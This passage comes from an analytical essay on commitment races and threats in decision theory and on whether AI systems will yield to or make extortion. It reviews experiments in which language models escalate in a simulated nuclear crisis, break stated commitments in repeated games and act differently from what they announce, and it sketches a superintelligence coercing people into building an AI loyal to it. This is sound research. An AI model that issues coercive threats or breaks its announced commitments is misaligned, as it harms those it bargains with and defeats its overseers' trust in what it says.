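When *n* is below 2/15, refusers reduce bullying without ending it, and they pay for doing so. Suppose nobody can tell who the refusers are, and the remaining drivers are narrow consequentialists who all commit with the same probability. In equilibrium, the share of all drivers who throw out their wheels is (2 − 15*n*)/13. A refuser crashes whenever she meets one, so she averages 1 + 15*n*:

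| Refusers | Drivers who commit | Average for a refuser | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 15.4% | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 1.75 | 2.81 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.50 | 2.92 |
| 13.3% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The other drivers benefit from the refusers, but the refusers do worse than the people they protect until the bullying stops altogether. So a narrow consequentialist has no reason to become a refuser if nobody will know about it.

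Parfit's assumption that people are transparent reverses this result. If drivers can recognise a refuser before they commit, nobody throws out their steering wheel against her, and she averages 3 against everyone. Narrow consequentialists still race when they meet each other, and average 2.69. A narrow consequentialist that understands this has a reason to become a visible refuser before anyone has committed against it.

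People who would give in to threats can also be safe if someone else punishes the bullies. Kokotajlo observed that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

### Opponents who don't adapt

Refusing deters would-be bullies only if they adapt to it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether they will. He discusses a "Fair Policy", close to Yudkowsky's rule, of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if opponents best-respond to it. But an agent that follows the policy doesn't best-respond to its opponents, because it doesn't want them to exploit it. An opponent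 may reason the same way and commit to a large demand, believing that most agents will comply as long as the demand is unconditional.

DiGiovanni also doubts that nearly all agents will adopt the same policy. Agents may have to bargain over high stakes before they are very capable. Two agents can use the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, or pay attention to different evidence about each other. The most effective way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different experiences may settle on different methods.

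Part of Yudkowsky's optimism comes from the prisoner's dilemma. He developed an earlier decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other could do no better than defect. DiGiovanni thinks that success in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence about bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they can achieve it with programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. In Chicken, or when dividing $10, each side prefers a different agreement, and becoming more capable doesn't obviously help them settle on one.

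He finds a similar gap in another of Yudkowsky's ideas, which applies when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side makes a series of counteroffers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. But an agent that expects its opponent to back down anyway may decline to take part, in case making disagreement less harmful makes the opponent less willing to back down.

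DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and thinks aggressive demands will be less common than fair ones because fewer kinds of agent will accept them. But he considers the arguments people give for expecting peace weaker than they think.

When Kokotajlo made a similar objection to the classifier, he distinguished harming someone from exploiting them, which means benefiting at their expense. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, although such an agent may still end up very unhappy. In the $10 game, an opponent who can't back down from demanding $6 harms the refuser, because she gets $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by accepting, but he doesn't exploit her, because he does no better than if he had asked for $5. So the classifier can do what it is meant to do even against opponents who never adapt.

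DiGiovanni agreed, but thought it "kind of trivially true" that you avoid exploitation if you never concede to bullies. He had doubted that an agent could do this robustly, without losing too much in other ways. He added that an opponent that carries out a ruinous threat isn't necessarily stupid, because it may have committed itself earlier, when the gamble looked good.

How much an agent loses by refusing then depends on how common such opponents are. Suppose a fraction *b* of drivers threw out their steering wheels long ago and will go straight whoever they meet. A refuser averages 3 − 13*b* and a driver who yields averages 3 − 2*b*, so the refuser loses an average of 11*b* and deters nobody. The loss is 0.11 if *b* is 1 per cent and 2.2 if *b* is 20 per cent, which leaves the refuser averaging only 0.4. Kokotajlo accepted that a narrow consequentialist will adopt the classifier only if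 it expects to meet few of these opponents, and that by the logic of commitment races some of them may already be committed. DiGiovanni thought they would probably be rare, since only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose would want to take such a risk.

### Punishing someone's idea of fairness

Soto objects that an opponent can use the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's rule against you. Suppose he believes he should get $7. He works out that you regard $5 as fair, and punishes you according to how far your standard is from his. If you best-respond, you will adopt his standard. You defended your rule by saying that it gives him a reason to be fair, but he can defend his punishment in the same way. Which of you should give way depends on which of you is adapting to the other, and this is the trade-off that Soto also found among updateless agents.

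Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents will bargain in a way that doesn't reward either side for trying to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent tries anyway, these agents will refuse to give the opponent what it wants. Soto accepted that superintelligences could do this, but asked why most of them would. Wanting a procedure that doesn't reward sophistication is an idea of fairness, and not every agent has to share it. A new superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and best-responding to it has a reason to be stubborn instead.

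### From one game to a decision theory

Wei Dai doubted that Yudkowsky's answer to the $10 game generalizes. Dai had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009, and believed that everyone who worked on them had got stuck in about the same place. He didn't know how to build Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even one as informal as his own UDT2. The $10 game has a known sum to divide, an obvious fair share and a single demand to answer. Two countries disputing a border, a trade route and an old insult have none of these, and would first have to agree on what they were dividing.

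Dai thought the eventual solution might look quite different, with everyone trying to win the races as cleverly as they could, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties he thought a solution would need, which were enough to rule out some naive proposals.

Kokotajlo went further and suggested that perhaps no simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists usually study does well among many different agents that can learn about one another and make commitments. He suggested that most ordinary people might do better than the best such algorithm. He proposed comparing decision theories with an imagined person who is exceptionally wise and virtuous and has good tools and a safe place to think. He also recommended studying history, because in some cultures people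 could bind themselves by swearing oaths and lost a great deal of status if they broke them. Cultures have also developed different ideas of fairness, and the historical record gives some evidence of how well those ideas worked when people who held different ones dealt with each other.

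## Whether AI systems will be narrow consequentialists

The race that Kokotajlo first described requires narrow consequentialists, so its importance for AI depends partly on whether anyone builds them. Kokotajlo has given reasons to expect that someone will and reasons to doubt it.

### Reasons to expect it

Kokotajlo wrote that experts asked for an account of rationality will cite causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the game theorist's rule of best-responding to one's opponent, all of which are narrowly consequentialist. Developers might deliberately build one of these into a system, or a system early in its development might pick the idea up from its surroundings, as people do. He described the chance of this only as "nonzero".

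Narrow consequentialism also works well for an agent acting alone, and in many situations with other agents. When a system is fixing a bug or proving a theorem, nobody created the problem expecting the system to give in. These tasks are like the landslide example, where a narrow consequentialist, an updateless agent and someone who refuses extortion on principle all pay the crew. Training on such tasks gives all three the same rewards, so it can't select against the narrow consequentialist.

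Kokotajlo's other reason is that a system might eventually be able to turn itself into something more sophisticated, but by then it may already be thinking about commitment races and caught up in them.

### What training on threats would reward

Suppose developers train a system on the farmer's problem, in a simulation where 30 per cent of extortionists threaten everybody and the rest threaten only those they correctly predict will pay. One simple training method makes an action more likely whenever it does better than the other actions tried in the same situation. Once an extortionist has blocked the road, the farmer loses 6 by paying and 10 by refusing, so the system learns to pay. Refusing would have kept many extortionists away, but the method doesn't reward this because it compares only what happens after a threat.

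Now suppose the developers create many versions of the system and keep those with the smallest total losses. Like the updateless farmer, a version that refuses loses about half as much as one that pays, so the versions that refuse survive. Natural selection is more like this second method, which may help explain why people resent extortion even when resentment leaves them worse off at the time.

The first method can also teach refusal if each run lasts long enough for later extortionists to react to earlier refusals. But the system may then learn only to protect its reputation, and still give in when nobody is watching. So whether a system trained among extortionists learns to refuse them depends partly on whether the training rewarded single actions or whole policies, and on whether the extortionists could adapt.

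### Whether such a system would stay that way

Kokotajlo thinks an agent that understands commitment races will move away from narrow consequentialism, which he called "a repulsor state, not an attractor state". The Chicken example shows why, since a visible refuser does better than narrow consequentialists do against one another. He also expects realistic agents, whether biological or artificial, not to start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody specifically builds them that way. Their history will probably have included many defences against exploitation, some of which may have become part of their minds.

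The first claim is plausible, but we can't infer from it what the agent will become. Parfit's threat-fulfiller has also stopped being a narrow consequentialist, and he is more dangerous than before. An agent that abandons narrow consequentialism by binding itself to an enormous demand is taking part in the commitment race.

It may also move only part of the way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, holds that an agent's attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so the attitudes of early AI systems and their makers could shape what later systems have reason to do. For example, the causal agent that rewrites itself at noon still gives in to anyone who copied its code before then.

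A language model could inherit defences against threats from the text it learns from, but that text was written by people who gave in to threats as well as by people who stood up to them.

### Learning from people

Wei Dai doubted that people are good teachers of how to handle threats. Many give in to threats of hell that he regards as bluffs, the heroes of popular films give in to villains, and governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. He suggested that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them would handle threats about as badly as people do. Kokotajlo agreed about systems that defer, but thought that systems that learn from people could in principle surpass them, depending on how they learn. He shared Dai's concern that future threats may be unlike anything in human experience, and expected people to handle them worse than they handle threats today.

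Dai also thought the consequences could be much worse than those of exploitation today. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work, and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

Kokotajlo nevertheless thought the most likely outcome was fairly peaceful. If AI systems took over the world and were only as competent at this as people, he expected them to squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually create a stable government. If AI did lead to a really nasty conflict, he put much of the probability on the systems having deferred to people. He put another large share, possibly larger, on people having built "naive consequentialists", knowingly or not.

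Dai hoped that AI safety researchers might improve matters, because their intuitions seem better than most people's. He pointed out that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is popular among them, whereas most philosophers apparently favour taking both. This is weak evidence about how they would handle threats, because an evidential agent takes one box when it can't see inside but still pays an extortionist.

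People also yield to threats differently from narrow consequentialists. A frightened person may give in without working out whether the threat would hurt them, so a system that imitates frightened people could give in to threats that a narrow consequentialist would ignore.

### How much to leave to later systems

DiGiovanni would mostly leave the choice of a bargaining strategy to smarter AI systems, which may understand bargaining better than people do, but he thinks people can safely put off less of the other work than this suggests. Commitment races are subtle, and a system that is good at solving problems alone, or at getting groups to cooperate, may still handle them badly. He considers it complacent to assume that early systems that might get into such races will think about them better than human specialists do.

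People could also make bad decisions first and lock them in. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who trains a system to follow the Fair Policy, which DiGiovanni had questioned, and adds no other safeguard. He also says that commitments to cooperate may need preparation before others will believe them, and that this preparation is separate from making a system do what its makers intend.

He doubts that all advanced systems will converge on one correct decision theory, at least before the important decisions have to be made. A system might then act rationally by its own standards but too recklessly by its makers'. He suggests, at a minimum, instructing systems to be cautious about difficult problems in decision theory when they think they must act without consulting anyone. But the people they consult would also have to understand the subject.

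### Language models under threat

If a language model is a narrow consequentialist, it should treat an option forced on it by an extortionist just as it treats the same option when it arises by chance. The experiment that comes closest to testing this was designed for another purpose. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) aimed to make models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to harm the user. Like the farmer's flowerpot, this surrogate goal gives extortionists something harmless to threaten.

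The team used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The team also gave each scenario a pointless threat, like "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas".

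Some models in the preliminary experiments seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. A narrow consequentialist would pay to prevent the rumours if that was cheaper, and would let the company bake its pizzas. So giving in to both kinds of threat doesn't fit the definition, and never giving in fits only if the models distrusted the extortionists or were worried about future demands.

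Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained few pointless threats. Someone who makes a strange threat in a text usually has reason to think it will work, so it is reasonable to predict that the target will give in. This would be an example of Dai's worry, with the model learning that people yield but not why.

The main results reveal little about how the models respond to threats by default, because the team rewrote the instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to stop them giving in to pointless threats. The results do show that developers can change which threats a model gives in to. Two methods worked about equally well, and both did far better than just explaining surrogate goals to the model. The first was further training on examples. In the second, which had fewer side effects, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into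 an ordinary one in a separate session, and answered the translation in a third session with no mention of surrogate goals.

The models are old, however. The team did the further training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. The experiment also included 1,216 scenarios in which money would burn for some reason other than a threat, and a model could stop it. But these scenarios weren't copies of the threat scenarios with the extortionist removed, so they don't provide the comparison with chance.

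### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models publicly announced their intentions, then privately chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

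No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes mere alerts and posturing.

A narrow consequentialist could have played the same way, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models don't yield. Threats in the game weren't binding. A model that threatened a nuclear strike could do something else on the same turn, so the threat didn't commit it the way removing the steering wheel commits a driver in a game of chicken. The models also cited their reputations. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". That reason concerns future consequences, like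 the reason for not handing lunch money to a bully. Some scenarios also encouraged aggression, for example by telling a leader that the opportunity might not come again.

There is better evidence that the models would bully. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. Payne notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Still, in the games without deadlines, models pressed harder against an opponent they expected to hold back. That is half of what Kokotajlo meant by calling narrow consequentialists both bullies and cowards.

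The simulation came close to testing whether models respond differently to accidents and deliberate attacks. It sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only that model about the accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. The opponent couldn't distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, so we can't tell from its response whether the difference mattered to it. Disclosing half of the accidents to the opponent would allow a comparison. The comparison would be imperfect, because a deliberate attack is evidence of more attacks to come and an accident isn't, so even a narrow consequentialist might respond to them differently.

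### What models announce and what they do

Payne also compared what the models announced with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when it took low-level actions, but it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time when it took middle-level actions. Gemini 3 Flash matched its announcements only about half the time overall.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their stated commitments in repeated games, where each group consisted of copies of one model. The table gives averages over ten rounds:

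| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |

In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. Claude broke every commitment in the first round of this game and only 6 per cent in the second. The volunteer's dilemma is the most like Chicken, because somebody has to make a sacrifice for the group and each player would prefer that someone else did. All three models often broke their commitments in that game. No model was the most reliable in every game, so a good record in one game is weak evidence of reliability in another. A model's announcement that it will go straight is therefore much less binding than a driver's throwing out her steering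 wheel.

The same caution applies to threats. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a transcript of three players in repeated Chicken. A player who goes straight while another gives way earns 7, and the other earns 2. If both give way, each earns 6. One model accused another player of betraying it again and threatened that it and the third player would both go straight unless that player committed to giving way. The model was clearly responding to earlier rounds, but because more rounds were coming, a narrow consequentialist could have made the same threat to improve its later payoffs.

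Ordinary one-round games avoid the problem of reputation, but they don't test whether a model would yield to a commitment its opponent has already made. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken, a version with a larger penalty for crashing, and a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. In Chicken and the demand game, the players choose at the same time, so a model can only guess whether its opponent will be stubborn.

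### The Center on Long-Term Risk's evaluations

In its 2026 agenda, the Center plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also plans to test whether models understand safe Pareto improvements, reason about them correctly and know which questions about them remain open. In another planned test, which more closely resembles a commitment race, the Center will give a model a high-stakes decision, with enough time and tools to investigate, and check whether the model commits before learning about less destructive ways to settle a conflict.

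The Center plans to start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents, and later to richer environments such as Project Kahn, Payne's simulation. It has found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, but calls this finding anecdotal. By its *Summer Update 2026*, it had posted a brief report on its first evaluations and was building a benchmark of models' understanding. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn about later models from today's.

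These evaluations could show that a model commits too hastily, but not whether it does so because it ignores history, since an updateless agent with a poor prior may be just as hasty.

### An experiment that would test the definition

None of the studies above compares an extorted option with the same option arising by chance. An experiment could do this with two versions of the restaurant owner's case. In the first, the company will spread a rumour that costs him $10,000 unless he pays a fee. In the second, a printer's honest mistake will spread the same rumour unless he pays the same fee to have the pages reprinted. In both, paying is certain to stop the rumour, nobody else will hear of the payment, and the owner is about to retire.

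The experimenters would then vary the fee. A narrow consequentialist pays anything below $10,000 in either version. If a model pays up to $9,000 to correct the mistake but only up to $6,000 to stop the company, its *k*, the weight it gives to being extorted, is about $3,000. The experimenters should also ask the model how likely payment is to work. If it trusts the printer more than the company, the difference may reflect its beliefs about the future and not its view of the past.

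A third version could separate updateless agents from those that refuse on principle. The company automatically sends its threat to every restaurant in town, without considering who is likely to pay. An updateless agent that accepts this description from the start pays, because refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat, but an agent that objects strongly enough to rewarding extortion still refuses. Transparent Newcomb would also help by separating updateless agents from narrow consequentialists. The usual version, with an opaque box, only separates causal agents from evidential ones.

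The experimenters should run each version both as a question about what the owner ought to do and as a task in which the model controls his bank account. A model may have read many times that one should never give in to blackmail, and repeat this when asked, but still make the payment when it controls the account. Its written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence either. When the AI company Anthropic investigates why a model misbehaved, it treats such reasoning cautiously and also looks at what the model appeared to believe and what alternatives it had.

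To test Kokotajlo's claim that understanding commitment races drives agents away from narrow consequentialism, the experimenters could explain these races to half of the models and let all of them make binding commitments before any threat arrives. If he is right, the models that pay in both of the first two versions should be especially likely to change after the explanation. The experimenters would also need to record what those models commit to, since some may commit to refusing threats and others to making them.
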